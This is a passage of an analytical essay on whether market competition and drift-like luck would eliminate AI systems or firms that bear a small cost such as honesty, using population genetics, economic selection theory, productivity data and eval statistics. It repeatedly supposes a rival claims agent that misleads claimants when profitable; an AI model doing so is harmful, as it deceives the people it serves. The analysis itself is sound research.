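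The evidence on genome size in animals supports Lynch much less. He argued that species with small populations accumulate useless DNA because selection is too weak to remove it, which would explain animals' large genomes. In *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* (2025), Marino, Debaecker and colleagues tested this in 807 animal species. Genomes do tend to be larger where drift seems stronger, but related species inherit both their genomes and their way of life from common ancestors, so they aren't independent cases. After allowing for that, Marino and colleagues found no evidence that stronger drift leads to a build-up of transposable elements, the self-copying stretches of DNA that account for most of the variation in genome size. Lewin and Eyre-Walker also found no link between small populations and large genomes after accounting for relatedness.

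This is compatible with the threshold, because weak selection against useless DNA isn't enough to make it accumulate. Something also has to supply the DNA, and species differ in how fast transposable elements copy themselves and how well cells suppress them. Below the threshold, knowing a trait's cost no longer helps much in predicting what happens to it.

A similar dispute concerns copying errors. Mutation rates vary about a thousandfold across living things and tend to be lower in species with a larger Ne, and *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* calls the drift barrier the best explanation so far. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* accepts that the drift barrier fits the contrast between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but finds it less clear that the barrier explains differences among vertebrates. The strongest objection is in *The rate and molecular spectrum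 of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, which estimates the barrier for several species and finds that actual mutation rates are well above it in all of them, and more than 3,000 times higher in yeast. If those estimates are right, something other than drift stopped selection from making copying more accurate, perhaps the cost of the extra accuracy.

Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, also disputes the energy figures, arguing that Lynch's cost for making an amino acid is 84 times too high because it includes energy the cell could have obtained by burning the ingredients instead. By Martin's count, an *E. coli* cell would need 44 billion ATP per division under Lynch's figures, but has only about 10 billion. Martin has a stake in the dispute because Lynch and Marinov rejected the theory, Martin's own, that complex cells needed mitochondria to supply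 the energy for their many genes.

Even if Martin is right, the threshold barely changes, because it depends on the fraction of the cell's energy budget that a gene uses. Lynch's method raises the energy estimate for the whole cell along with the estimate for the gene. On the figures Martin prefers, a base pair takes 22 ATP out of 5.8 billion, or about four parts in a billion, compared with three in the chapter. Similarly, two people can disagree about what an hour of AI computing costs and still agree that a safety check uses 1% of it.

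### Why the effective population is smaller than the head count

Humans number about eight billion, but our long-term effective population size (Ne) is around 20,000. Lewin and Eyre-Walker estimated Ne by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate. This gives an average over a long stretch of the species' past. Their estimates range from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88 million for a single-celled *Paramecium*, with a median of 61,000 for mammals. They also roughly estimated the head counts of 50 of the species. On average, a species with ten times as many members had an Ne only 1.23 times as large.

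One reason Ne can be lower than N is that some parents have far more offspring than others. In an idealised population of size N, two members of a new round have the same parent with probability 1/N. Unequal success raises that probability, which lowers Ne. Suppose one member of a population of a million produces 10% of the next round. The chance that two members of that round both come from it is 10% of 10%, or 1%, so Ne for that round can't be more than 100, however many other members there are.

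Bottlenecks have a similar effect, because chance can change a population more in one small round than in many large ones. A population that has 1,000 members for nine rounds and ten members for one round has an Ne of about 92 over the whole period, though its average size is 901.

Shared ancestry lowers Ne further. When offspring inherit everything from one parent, a trait succeeds or fails together with the others. A bacterium with a very useful mutation will leave many descendants, all of which will inherit its other traits, including slightly costly ones. Sex breaks up these combinations, so selection can act on each trait separately. Schavemaker and Lynch therefore list the amount of genetic shuffling among the things that determine Ne.

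These effects probably don't account for everything. *High germline mutation rates, but not extreme population outbreaks, influence genetic diversity* describes Lewontin's paradox as still unresolved: genetic diversity varies far less between species than head counts do. So there is no general rule for converting a head count into an Ne, even in biology after decades of work.

### What the population is for AI

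The threshold for AI depends on what counts as one member of the population. Taking every member as independent and equally successful gives the lowest threshold possible for each choice:

| What counts as a member | Head count | Lowest possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory | 5 | 20% |
| A published model | 1.86 million (Hugging Face) | 0.00005% |
| A running copy of a model | 1 billion (for illustration) | 0.0000001% |

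The choice of unit changes the threshold by a factor of 200 million, enough to reverse the conclusion about almost any cost discussed so far. The right unit is one that can differ from others in the value and succeed or fail separately from them.

If each laboratory has one policy on honesty and applies it to everything it sells, then the members of the population are the laboratories. In the Moran process with five competitors, a lean newcomer with a 10% advantage takes over about 24% of the time, and even one that grows twice as fast as its rivals takes over only about 52% of the time. These figures exaggerate the role of luck, because the Moran process eliminates a competitor at every step, while a real laboratory usually survives a bad year with less revenue. For firms, growth volatility is a better measure of luck than the number of competitors. Still, anyone who expects a 1% cost to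 decide a contest between five laboratories needs some reason to think that luck will mostly cancel out.

Published models are much more numerous, but their success is very unequal, as it was in the IBM family that Laufer and colleagues traced. By the calculation above, if one base model is the parent of 10% of all new models, Ne for that round is at most 100 and the threshold is at least 1%. If it is the parent of 30%, Ne is at most 11. In both cases, the number of models on the site hardly affects Ne. Researchers could estimate Ne from family trees like Laufer and colleagues' by counting how often two new models share a parent.

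This reasoning assumes that the popular model's success is unrelated to the value. Honesty spreads by luck if developers choose a model for its programming ability and it also happens to be honest. But if they choose it because it will write misleading letters, that is selection, and its many descendants indicate how strong the selection is. Developers can also use further training or model merging to separate traits that arrive together, which partly serves the same function as sex in biology. The easier this becomes, the more precisely competition can remove a slightly disadvantageous trait from an otherwise successful model.

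Counting running copies usually overstates the population size that matters for selection. A billion copies of two models are still only two types, because all copies of a model hold the same value at the same cost and share the same luck. Suppose each model has 500 million copies. If chance affected each copy independently, it would typically move the honest model's share by about 0.0016 percentage points in a round. But one faulty update that makes the honest model grow 10% less than its rival lowers its share by 2.5 points. Independent luck would produce swings that large only in a population of about 400. This comparison works only while the two models are about equally common, because a shared setback takes few percentage points from a type that is already rare. Kimura also considered this kind of luck, and showed that an advantageous type can die out even in a large population if its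 advantage varies enough from one generation to the next.

Copies of a model would count as separate members of the population if each changed independently. In the future that Hendrycks describes, AIs modify themselves many times an hour. If each running agent had its own modifications, and users or other AIs copied whichever agents did best, the population could be enormous. Selection could then act on costs far smaller than any it can act on between laboratories, provided that each agent's success depended mostly on its own behaviour and that no single agent became the parent of a large share of the rest. An operator could prevent this by restoring every agent to the same approved version at the end of each day. That would make the billion agents copies of one model again and erase any advantage that one of them had gained by dropping a costly value.

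## How chance variation in growth protects firms with a small cost

Growth volatility is the better measure of luck for firms. It is the standard deviation of a firm's yearly growth rate due to chance events. If two rivals each have a volatility of 20%, luck outweighs any cost that slows growth by less than about 1.7 percentage points a year. Economists have debated since 1950 how thoroughly competition removes firms that earn less than the maximum possible profit, and in some of their models even the smallest shortfall eventually eliminates a firm.

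### The market-selection hypothesis

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists needn't assume that managers know how to maximise profit. Firms try all sorts of things, and only those that make a profit last. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving.

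Alchian argues that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, and he stresses that it need not make the largest possible profit. An honest claims firm that keeps 4% of its revenue as profit meets this condition, as does a lean rival that keeps 5%. Alchian also gave luck a large role, which he illustrated with a game from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm's long life is therefore not evidence of skill until we know how many firms started.

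In 1953 Milton Friedman used the idea to defend standard economic theory. He argued that a business prospers when its behaviour happens to match profit maximisation and loses resources when it doesn't, so economists can treat the survivors as if they all maximised profit. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, also quote Stephen Enke, who wrote in 1951 that active competition leaves only firms that have "almost or completely" optimised. A firm with a cost of 0.1% has almost optimised, so it could be among the survivors Enke describes.

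Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his 1964 dissertation, using simple models of an industry. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalled that the conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Tokumaru explains these assumptions in *Innovation and Organization*. Firms must follow lasting rules, since selection can't favour a way of doing business that changes every month. Selection also acts on what firms do, whatever rule produced it, so two firms with different rules can coexist indefinitely if the rules lead to the same actions in current conditions. For example, an agent that refuses to mislead claimants and an agent that misleads them whenever it is profitable will write the same letters as long as misleading is unprofitable. Competition can eliminate one of them only if conditions change and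 stay changed for long enough.

Winter later added that a firm's traits succeed or fail together, just as a model's traits do when developers choose it for its programming ability. A very good solution to one problem can make up for blunders elsewhere, and imitators may copy the blunders along with the solution.

### What economists proved

The strongest theorems are about investors, whose handicap is a wrong belief. Suppose two people bet repeatedly on a fair coin. One believes the chance of heads is 50%, and the other believes it is 60%. On every toss, each divides all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. The ratio of the mistaken bettor's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, after heads and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, after tails. One head and one tail together reduce this ratio by 4%, a handicap of about 2% per toss.

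Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that a trader ends up with all the wealth if their betting rule gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share whatever happens. Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) dropped the fixed betting rules and let traders choose for themselves. They assumed that all traders are equally patient, that the economy's total output is bounded, and that markets are complete, meaning traders can trade a contract on every possible outcome. Under these assumptions, if at least one trader has correct beliefs, everyone with wrong beliefs eventually loses everything. They lose it by willingly selling their claims on futures they think impossible, one of which then happens. Traders' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

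This result holds for any error, however small, so it is probably the closest thing in economics to a proof that any cost is enough. But it describes what happens over infinite time. A bettor who believes that the chance of heads is 51% falls behind the correct bettor by an average of only 0.02% per toss. To have a 95% chance of being ahead, the correct bettor needs about 270 tosses against someone who believes 60%, and about 27,000 against someone who believes 51%.

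A bettor can also make up for a mistaken belief by reinvesting more. If the bettor who believes 60% reinvests 98% of their wealth each round and the correct bettor reinvests only 96%, the mistaken bettor slowly wins. A firm with a costly value could do the same by paying its owners less.

When the assumptions fail, people with wrong beliefs can survive. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1990 that mistaken traders can earn higher average returns than accurate ones because they take more risk, and argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley reply that average returns don't determine survival, and that the 1991 model takes prices as given, so accurate traders can't exploit the others' mistakes. But they also found that when markets are incomplete, overly optimistic traders can win by pushing asset prices so high that accurate traders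 prefer to spend their money now and save too little to last.

Two later results weaken the hypothesis further. Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield showed in 2006 that mistaken traders can still move prices after their share of wealth has become negligible. Borovička (2020) found that such traders can survive, or even take over, if people's attitude to risk is separate from their willingness to shift spending between years.

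Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, with no luck. If all the owners are equally patient, a firm with a consistently higher return drives out its rivals. But as Winter had suspected, the ranking of returns can change, because a profitable firm's expansion changes prices, and another firm may then be more profitable. In some of their examples, the market cycles forever.

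In Dutta and Radner's (1999) model, which includes luck, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. The firms most likely to last give up some profit for safety.

A value could improve a firm's chances in the same way. A firm that grows 20% one year and shrinks 20% the next has an average growth rate of zero but ends up 4% smaller. This effect lowers long-run growth by about 2 points a year at 20% volatility and 1 point at 14%. So if honesty lowers a firm's average growth by 1 point but reduces its volatility from 20% to 14%, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, the firm's long-run growth stays about the same.

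### From a cost to slower growth

To compare a cost with volatility, we have to know how much the cost slows growth. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, describe two ways efficiency can lead to growth. An efficient firm can charge less than its rivals and take their customers, or it can charge the same and reinvest a larger profit. However, the researchers found that both links were weak among Italian and French manufacturers.

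Take reinvestment first. Suppose the lean claims firm has a profit margin of 5%, and honesty costs its rival 1% of revenue. That is a fifth of the margin, so the honest firm keeps 4%. If each dollar of capital supports two dollars of sales a year and both firms reinvest all their profit, the lean firm grows 10% a year and the honest firm 8%. In general,

growth gap = cost × share of profit reinvested × yearly sales per dollar of capital

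If both firms paid out half their profit, the gap would be 1 point instead of 2. The honest firm could close that gap by paying out three-eighths of its profit while its rival still paid out half. The margin doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how much bad luck a firm can absorb. At a margin of 1%, the same cost would take all the honest firm's profit, and at half a percent the firm would lose money and fail Alchian's test.

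The honest firm could instead keep its margin and charge 1% more. The effect depends on how sensitive customers are to price and whether they keep leaving. If the firm loses 3% of its customers once, it becomes 3% smaller and then grows as fast as its rival. That loss doesn't compound, and it would be too small to notice at a volatility of 20%. But if 3% of its customers move to the lean firm every year, the honest firm shrinks by 3% a year while a rival of equal size grows by 3%, a gap of 6 percentage points. Switching costs slow this movement of customers.

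In the extreme case, the two products are identical, buyers know both prices, and switching is free. A job costs the lean firm $100 and the honest firm $100.10. The lean firm can charge $100.09 and win every sale, because the honest firm would lose a cent on each job if it matched that price. A cost of 0.1% then removes the honest firm in a single round, no matter how much growth usually varies.

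This requires steady costs and a lean firm with enough capacity to serve everyone. If chance independently moves each firm's costs up or down by about 2% from year to year, the honest firm will be cheaper in 49% of years. Either firm would need large reserves to survive the years in which it sold nothing, but the 0.1% difference in cost would hardly affect which lasted longer.

### Two illustrations

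Both illustrations assume two firms that start at the same size and whose average growth rates differ by *c* a year. Each firm's growth has a volatility σ of 20%, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic concrete. The chance variation in growth is independent between the firms and from year to year.

*Illustration 1: how long until the lean firm is probably ahead?* After *T* years, the lean firm's average lead, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes, is *cT*. Luck gives that lead a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(2*T*), where the 2 is there because both firms have luck. The lean firm is ahead with 95% probability once its average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which happens after

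*T* = 2 × (1.645 × 0.2 / *c*)² years

*Illustration 2: which firm lasts?* Now suppose that a firm closes when it falls to a tenth of its rival's size. Write *L* for the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. The honest firm is the survivor with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*cL*/σ²))

| Growth gap *c* | Years until the lean firm is ahead with 95% probability | Chance that the honest firm is the survivor | Average years until one firm closes |
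|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 0.3% | 23 |
| 1% | 2,200 | 36% | 65 |
| 0.1% | 216,000 | 49% | 66 |

Dividing the growth gap by ten multiplies the wait in the first illustration by a hundred. With a gap of 1%, the lean firm would typically be more than two billion times its rival's size after 2,200 years, but a real firm would close before it shrank to a billionth of its rival's size. In the second illustration, one of the two firms closes after about 65 years on average, and more than a third of the time the lean firm is the one that closes.

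The survival formula is the same as Kimura's, which simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(Ne × *s*)) for a type that starts with half the population. Here *L*/σ² takes the place of Ne, and σ²/*L* takes the place of the drift threshold 1/Ne. With these numbers the threshold is 0.04/2.3, or about 1.7% a year, and the two firms behave like an idealised population of 58. In the claims business above, where a 1% cost slows growth by 2 points, the threshold corresponds to a cost of about 0.9%.

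The threshold depends on the square of volatility, so it is sensitive to the assumed 20%. A volatility of 10% would lower it to about 0.4%, and 40% would raise it to about 7%. The threshold also depends on how small a firm can get before it closes. If firms could shrink to a hundredth of their rival's size before closing, *L* would double and the threshold would halve, because selection would have more time to act.

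This also explains how every error can be fatal in the theorems about traders. Luck can permanently save a costly type only by eliminating its competitor, and a trader who has lost all but a billionth of their wealth can still place bets. Because no trader ever closes, *L* is infinite and the threshold is zero.

### What breaks the model

The firms' luck may be correlated, since a recession or a new regulation affects both. Shared luck doesn't change which firm is ahead. If the correlation between their growth rates is 0.75, the threshold falls to a quarter of its value, about 0.4%, and the honest firm's chance of surviving a growth gap of 1% falls from 36% to 9%. The model also leaves out bankruptcy. Real firms close when they run out of money, whatever size their rivals are, so a bad year for the whole industry may bankrupt a firm with a 4% margin and spare one with 5%.

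Luck that carries over from year to year raises the threshold. If half of each year's luck persists into the next, the same 20% volatility produces three times as much long-run variance as it would without persistence, and the threshold rises to about 5%. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck persists and is occasionally very large. Outstanding results then increasingly come from luck, and selection can favour less skilled firms.

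Outside money can help or hurt the honest firm. Friedman acknowledged that it could keep an unprofitable business going. In their 2002 model, Blume and Easley found that if all investors have correct expectations, they never fund the less profitable firm, so even a tiny cost keeps it from opening, and the two firms never compete. If investors disagree, the less profitable firm lasts as long as the investors who believe in it, and in some of the examples those investors get richer despite being wrong. For a company that depends on investors, a value's survival may therefore depend more on who has money to invest than on the company's own growth.

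The illustrations stop when one firm closes, so they leave out new entrants. Suppose a new lean firm of equal size replaces each one that fails. With a growth gap of 1%, the honest firm has about a 5% chance of outlasting three lean firms in a row. But a firm with no handicap would have only a 12.5% chance, so most of the danger again comes from the supply of lean newcomers. Winter made the converse point that a less viable type can dominate an industry if enough firms of that type keep entering.

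Finally, firms can imitate each other. Alchian expected them to copy whatever successful firms seemed to have in common, but volatile growth makes this unreliable. With a growth gap of 1%, the honest firm has about a 46% chance of being the larger of the two after ten years, so a newcomer that copies the larger firm will copy honesty nearly half the time. Managers, however, can cut a cost without waiting to see which firm grows faster. If the honest firm's accounts show that it spends 1% of revenue on checking letters for misleading sentences, a new finance director could quickly end the checks, however volatile growth is. The director is less likely to go after the money the firm gives up by refusing to mislead people, because the accounts don't show it.

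## Whether real industries remove costly firms

Factories that make the same product differ in efficiency by far more than any cost of honesty considered so far. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews two decades of data on individual businesses. In the average US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs) makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same labour, machinery and materials. In China and India, the ratio is above five.

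Productivity gaps between US factories in the same industry have not narrowed, on average, since the 1980s. *A Joint Project*, run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau, covers 86 manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. In the average industry in 1987, the plant at the 75th percentile had 1.59 times the total factor productivity of the plant at the 25th. By 2021 the ratio was 1.70. For output per hour, which also depends on how much machinery each worker has, the ratio rose from 2.3 to 2.6. Even among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, one of the most uniform industries, total factor productivity was 30% higher at the 75th-percentile plant than at the 25th.

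With productivity differences this large, a small cost barely changes a plant's rank. If productivity follows a bell curve with the average spread of 2021, a 1% cost moves the median plant to the 49th percentile, and a 10% cost moves it to the 39th.

Individual plants don't keep their productivity rankings for long, though. Syverson reports that, on average, 60–80% of a productivity gap between plants remains a year later, so half of it disappears within one and a half to three years. Part of the change is measurement error, and part is managers fixing problems or running into new ones. A firm that refuses to mislead people has a cost it doesn't intend to fix, so these figures don't show how long it would survive.

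### Whether efficient firms grow faster

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested selection directly on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007. They measured productivity as value added (revenue minus all non-labour costs) per employee. They first split each industry's productivity growth into improvements inside firms and shifts of employment towards more productive firms. In the median industry, the shifts contributed 10% of the growth in France, 9% in the US and 6% in the UK. In Germany they contributed −1%, meaning employment moved slightly towards less productive firms.

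The researchers then estimated that productivity could account for a median of 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the US and 14% in the UK. Bottazzi and colleagues had earlier found only 3–5% in France and Italy, but their method left out each firm's average productivity over the period, which is the part most like a permanent cost.

Including the average made little difference, because nearly all the explanatory power came from changes in productivity. In the median industry, a firm with 1% higher productivity this year grew about 0.2 percentage points faster, but a firm with 1% higher productivity last year grew about 0.2 points slower. Suppose the claims firm adopts a value that permanently lowers its productivity by 1%. On these estimates, it grows 0.2 points less in the first year. From the second year the two effects cancel, so it keeps pace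 with its rivals but stays 0.2% smaller than it would have been. If the firm instead grew only by reinvesting all its profits, as in the earlier example, a cost of 1% of revenue would slow its growth by 2 points every year.

These are correlations, and part of the link may come from higher sales raising productivity. For example, a large order raises a firm's sales and its value added per worker in the same year. Dosi and colleagues considered several such biases and concluded that they would probably make selection look stronger than it is.

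Their own explanation for the weak result is less reassuring. Official statistics put manufacturers that don't compete with each other, such as Fiat and Ferrari, in one industry. Productivity could therefore decide who grows within each segment and still appear unimportant across the whole industry. Cantner, Krüger and Söllner found some support for this in the German market for compact cars. When they compared individual models by quality and price, market share moved towards the better offers, much as the odds rule implies. Two agents that settle the same claims for the same insurers also compete directly, so they are closer to the compact-car case than to the industry-wide one.

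Efficient firms may also use their advantage to earn more profit rather than to grow. Bottazzi and colleagues found that differences in efficiency mostly produced lasting differences in profitability. In such an industry, an honest firm would earn less than its rival year after year without shrinking.

Selection seems to be somewhat stronger among small firms. Dosi and colleagues compared firms above and below 250 employees in industries where both groups had contributed to productivity growth. Shifts between firms made up a larger part of the small firms' contribution than of the large firms' in 18 of 20 British industries and 10 of 11 American ones. The difference was much less consistent in France and Germany.

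### Whether inefficient firms close

Selection might act mainly by closing firms, but the four-country data can't show whether it does, because a firm that closed looks the same in them as one whose records are missing. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) uses a survey that followed US firms from their founding in 2004 until 2011 and recorded which ones shut down. Its results on growth resemble the earlier ones. Productivity accounted for 19–21% of the variation in growth, nearly all of it through changes in productivity, and profit margins accounted for only 1.4%.

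Closure, by contrast, depended on the level of productivity and hardly at all on recent changes, so a permanent cost does raise a firm's risk of closing. In a typical year, 9.1% of the least productive fifth of firms closed, compared with 4.3% of the most productive fifth. If those rates continued, closures alone would halve the number of bottom-group firms relative to top-group firms in about 13 years.

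But productivity accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closure, while the year, the industry and the state where the firm operated together accounted for about 40%. Among the firms that shut down, 29% were in the top two fifths for productivity. Owners' characteristics, such as age, education and experience, accounted for about 11% of the variation when added to the analysis. Earlier work by Gimeno and others suggests one reason is that owners have different thresholds for giving up, and those who get more than money from the work will put up with poor results for longer. An owner who cares about honesty could likewise keep a less profitable firm open.

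The start-up data also suggest selection on efficiency is weaker in young, technical industries. Productivity accounted for about 11% of the variation in growth among high-tech start-ups and 20% among other start-ups. Dosi and colleagues suggest that credit may keep innovative firms in business until their products are ready. They also cite a study by Esteve-Pérez and others in which higher productivity reduced a firm's risk of closing only once its product was old and firms competed on cost. If AI follows this pattern, a cost that is harmless to a firm now could threaten its survival once products stop improving and buyers choose on price.

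### Efficiency, demand and pressure to improve

Most of these studies measure output by revenue, so a bakery appears more productive if it can charge more for the same loaf because it has no competitor nearby. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) uses separate data on quantities and prices for products such as concrete, bread and block ice. Plants that were physically more efficient tended to charge less, so revenue hid part of their advantage. Earlier studies had therefore understated how much both efficiency and strong demand help a plant survive. Differences in demand mattered more for survival than differences in efficiency. A claims firm with loyal customers may be safer than a rival with slightly lower costs but no such customers.

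In *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2020) studied ready-mix concrete plants, which compete only with others nearby because the concrete hardens within hours. Plants in more competitive areas are more productive on average. Competition might cause this through selection, by closing inefficient plants and moving their customers to better ones, or it might make each plant improve. Backus tested for selection in three ways and found no evidence that it was stronger in competitive markets. All three tests suggested that plants improved, perhaps because managers paid more attention or plants specialised.

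Competitive pressure can make a firm drop a costly value without closing the firm, and this threatens such values more than weak selection between firms protects them. A concrete plant can respond to pressure by wasting less and otherwise stay the same. A claims firm can respond by ending its honesty checks, and because it survives, a study of firm growth and closure would count it as a case where selection did nothing. The four-country results are consistent with this, since most productivity growth took place inside firms.

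### Employers who discriminate

Managers would gladly eliminate most inefficiency, but an employer who discriminates chooses to bear the cost, which makes discrimination a closer historical parallel to a costly value. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker described employers who dislike hiring black workers and act as if those workers cost more than their actual wage. If enough employers feel this way, black workers earn less than equally able white workers, and an employer without the prejudice can produce more cheaply by hiring them. Becker predicted that in a competitive industry, unprejudiced employers would expand and take business from prejudiced ones.

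The cost of discriminating in hiring can be substantial. Suppose wages take up half of a firm's revenue, and equally able workers from the excluded group earn 10% less. A rival that hires half its staff from that group saves 5% of its wage bill, or 2.5% of revenue. If the rival has a profit margin of 5%, the discriminating firm has a margin of 2.5%.

Even so, discrimination has lasted. In 2004 Devah Pager, Bruce Western and Bart Bonikowski sent matched applicants with equivalent résumés to apply for entry-level jobs in New York. Black applicants received a callback or job offer about half as often as white ones, 40 years after federal law banned such discrimination.

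Becker's model contains one explanation. As unprejudiced firms hire more black workers, they bid up those workers' wages. Once the wage gap closes, a prejudiced firm can employ only white workers at no extra cost, so its prejudice can survive competition. An honest claims firm's cost may not disappear this way, because the profit from misleading a claimant need not shrink as more firms do it. Prejudice may also have no net cost to begin with if customers or other employees share it.

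In *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (2016), Pager followed up on the employers in the New York experiment and reported that 36% of those that had discriminated were out of business six years later, compared with 17% of the others. A major strength of the study is that it observed employers' behaviour before any of them failed. But the sample was small, and a single test is a noisy way to identify a discriminating employer. Employers also weren't randomly assigned to discriminate, so those who passed over good applicants may have failed because they were bad managers in other ways.

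The size of the difference suggests that they often are. Pager's figures imply that discriminating firms closed about 2.4 times as fast. In the start-up data, a firm with 1% lower average productivity had only about a 0.15% higher rate of closure. At that rate, discriminating firms would have to be hundreds of times less productive than the others for productivity alone to explain Pager's result. Even if productivity had five times as large an effect, they would have to be about a third as productive, and discrimination is very unlikely to reduce productivity that much.

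In *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2014), Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner studied Austrian start-ups, treating a low share of women among a firm's employees as a sign of prejudice. They found that firms with very few women for their industry closed about 18 months sooner than firms with a typical share. Firms with unusually many women did no better than typical ones, which fits Becker's account. A low share could also reflect the kind of work a firm does or who lives nearby, so the link to prejudice is indirect. Firms that started with very few women and survived later hired more of them, a result that resembles Backus's.

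Studies of deregulation give better evidence about the effect of competition, because the change came from outside the firms. From the 1970s, US states removed limits on where banks could open branches and which other banks they could buy. *The Division of Spoils*, by Sandra Black and Philip Strahan, reports that men's wages in banking then fell by about 12% and women's by about 3%, while women gained a larger share of managerial jobs. The banks had apparently been sharing their protected profits mainly with men. Ross Levine, Alexey Levkov and Yona Rubinstein studied the rest of the economy, where easier credit helped new firms to open. In states with more racial bias, deregulation reduced the unexplained wage gap between black and white workers by about a quarter within five years. Neither study followed individual prejudiced firms to see whether they closed, changed their hiring or stopped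 affecting wages.

*Importing Equality?*, by Black and Elizabeth Brainerd, found a similar result for trade. It compared US manufacturing industries that a few firms dominated with industries that were already competitive. When imports rose, the unexplained wage gap between men and women narrowed faster in the concentrated industries, where higher profits had made discrimination easier to afford. But imports also eliminated jobs, and if the lowest-paid women lost theirs, the gap would have narrowed even if no employer discriminated less.

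The main evidence against Becker's prediction comes from a study by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske. Among US plants with market power, those that employed more women were more profitable, which suggests that the others were giving up profit by discriminating. Yet the study found little sign that, over five years, the discriminating plants grew more slowly or were bought by less prejudiced owners.

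### How large a cost industries tolerate

The start-up data allow a rough estimate of how long closures would take to remove a costly type of firm. About 6.5% of the firms closed in an average year. A 1% shortfall in productivity would raise that to about 6.51%. The table shows how long this difference would take to halve the ratio of costly firms to otherwise identical rivals, assuming that both grow equally fast while open and that no firm changes its practices. Measurement error weakens the estimated link between productivity and closure, so the last column assumes that the true effect is five times the estimate.

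| Productivity shortfall | Years to halve the odds, as estimated | Years if the effect is five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 650 | 130 |
| 50% | 90 | 15 |

A value that costs a firm 1% of revenue lowers its value added by more than 1%, because value added is only part of revenue. If value added is half of revenue, the shortfall is 2% and the wait in the first row halves. The estimate comes from seven years of data on young firms that went through a financial crisis, so the figures in the thousands mean only that closures would take far longer than the industry is likely to last.

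Even allowing for measurement error, industries probably don't remove small costs quickly. Measurement error does exaggerate how much firms differ, and Syverson describes how hard it is to value machinery or the quality of labour. But he also reports that plants differ even more when economists measure physical output instead of revenue, so differences in price don't explain the spread. The growth estimate is already close to zero, and a correction would have to multiply it many times over to reach the 2 points a year in the reinvestment example.

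On this evidence, a firm in an ordinary industry can bear a 1% cost indefinitely and a 10% cost for a century or more, as long as its owners are willing to keep paying it. A firm half as productive as its rivals might last for decades. These figures probably overstate how long a costly AI agent would last if customers could replace it in an afternoon with another that does the same job, and the German compact cars are a better guide to that case than manufacturing as a whole.

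## Whether tests and customers can detect a small performance cost

Even a customer who could replace an AI agent in an afternoon needs a reason to do it. If honesty makes an agent fail one extra job in a thousand, the insurer that uses it may never notice, and neither may the developer choosing which version to sell. A cost affects competition only if it shows up somewhere, such as in a benchmark score, users' votes, a trial on live customers, sales or the accounts. It has to be several percentage points to stand out on a typical benchmark, but a difference of a fraction of a cent can stand out on a bill.

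### How many questions it takes

Suppose a developer tests the honest claims agent and its lean rival, and each passes about 70% of the questions. The standard formula for how many questions each agent must answer is

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests between equally good agents. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which is called its power. A single pass-or-fail answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the difference between two agents' answers has twice that, 0.42. Detecting a gap of 1 percentage point therefore takes about 33,000 questions per agent. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap of 0.1 points takes about 3.3 million. If honesty makes an agent fail 1% of the jobs it would otherwise have completed, the gap is 0.7 points, which takes about 67,000.

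Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out two ways to bring these numbers down. Developers can give both agents the same questions and compare them question by question, which cancels much of the luck in which questions came up. They can also have each agent answer every question several times and average the results. In Miller's version of the formula, the variance becomes

variance = *D* + *A*/*K*

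Here *D* is how much the true difference between the agents varies from question to question, *A* is the variance from both agents' answers to the same question changing from try to try, and *K* is the number of tries.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both parts for many pairs of models. On a curve that fits the data well, about half of a single model's variance comes from the questions and half from the answers. Models of similar ability also tend to get the same questions wrong, so *D* is usually smaller than *A*. *D* was less than a quarter of *A* on a mathematics test, and about a thirty-sixth of *A* when Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point. The table is based on the assumption that *D* is a tenth of *A*.

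| Method, at a 70% pass rate | 10-point gap | 1-point gap | 0.1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one try each | 330 | 33,000 | 3.3 million |
| Same questions, one try each | 180 | 18,000 | 1.8 million |
| Same questions, ten tries each | 33 | 3,300 | 330,000 |

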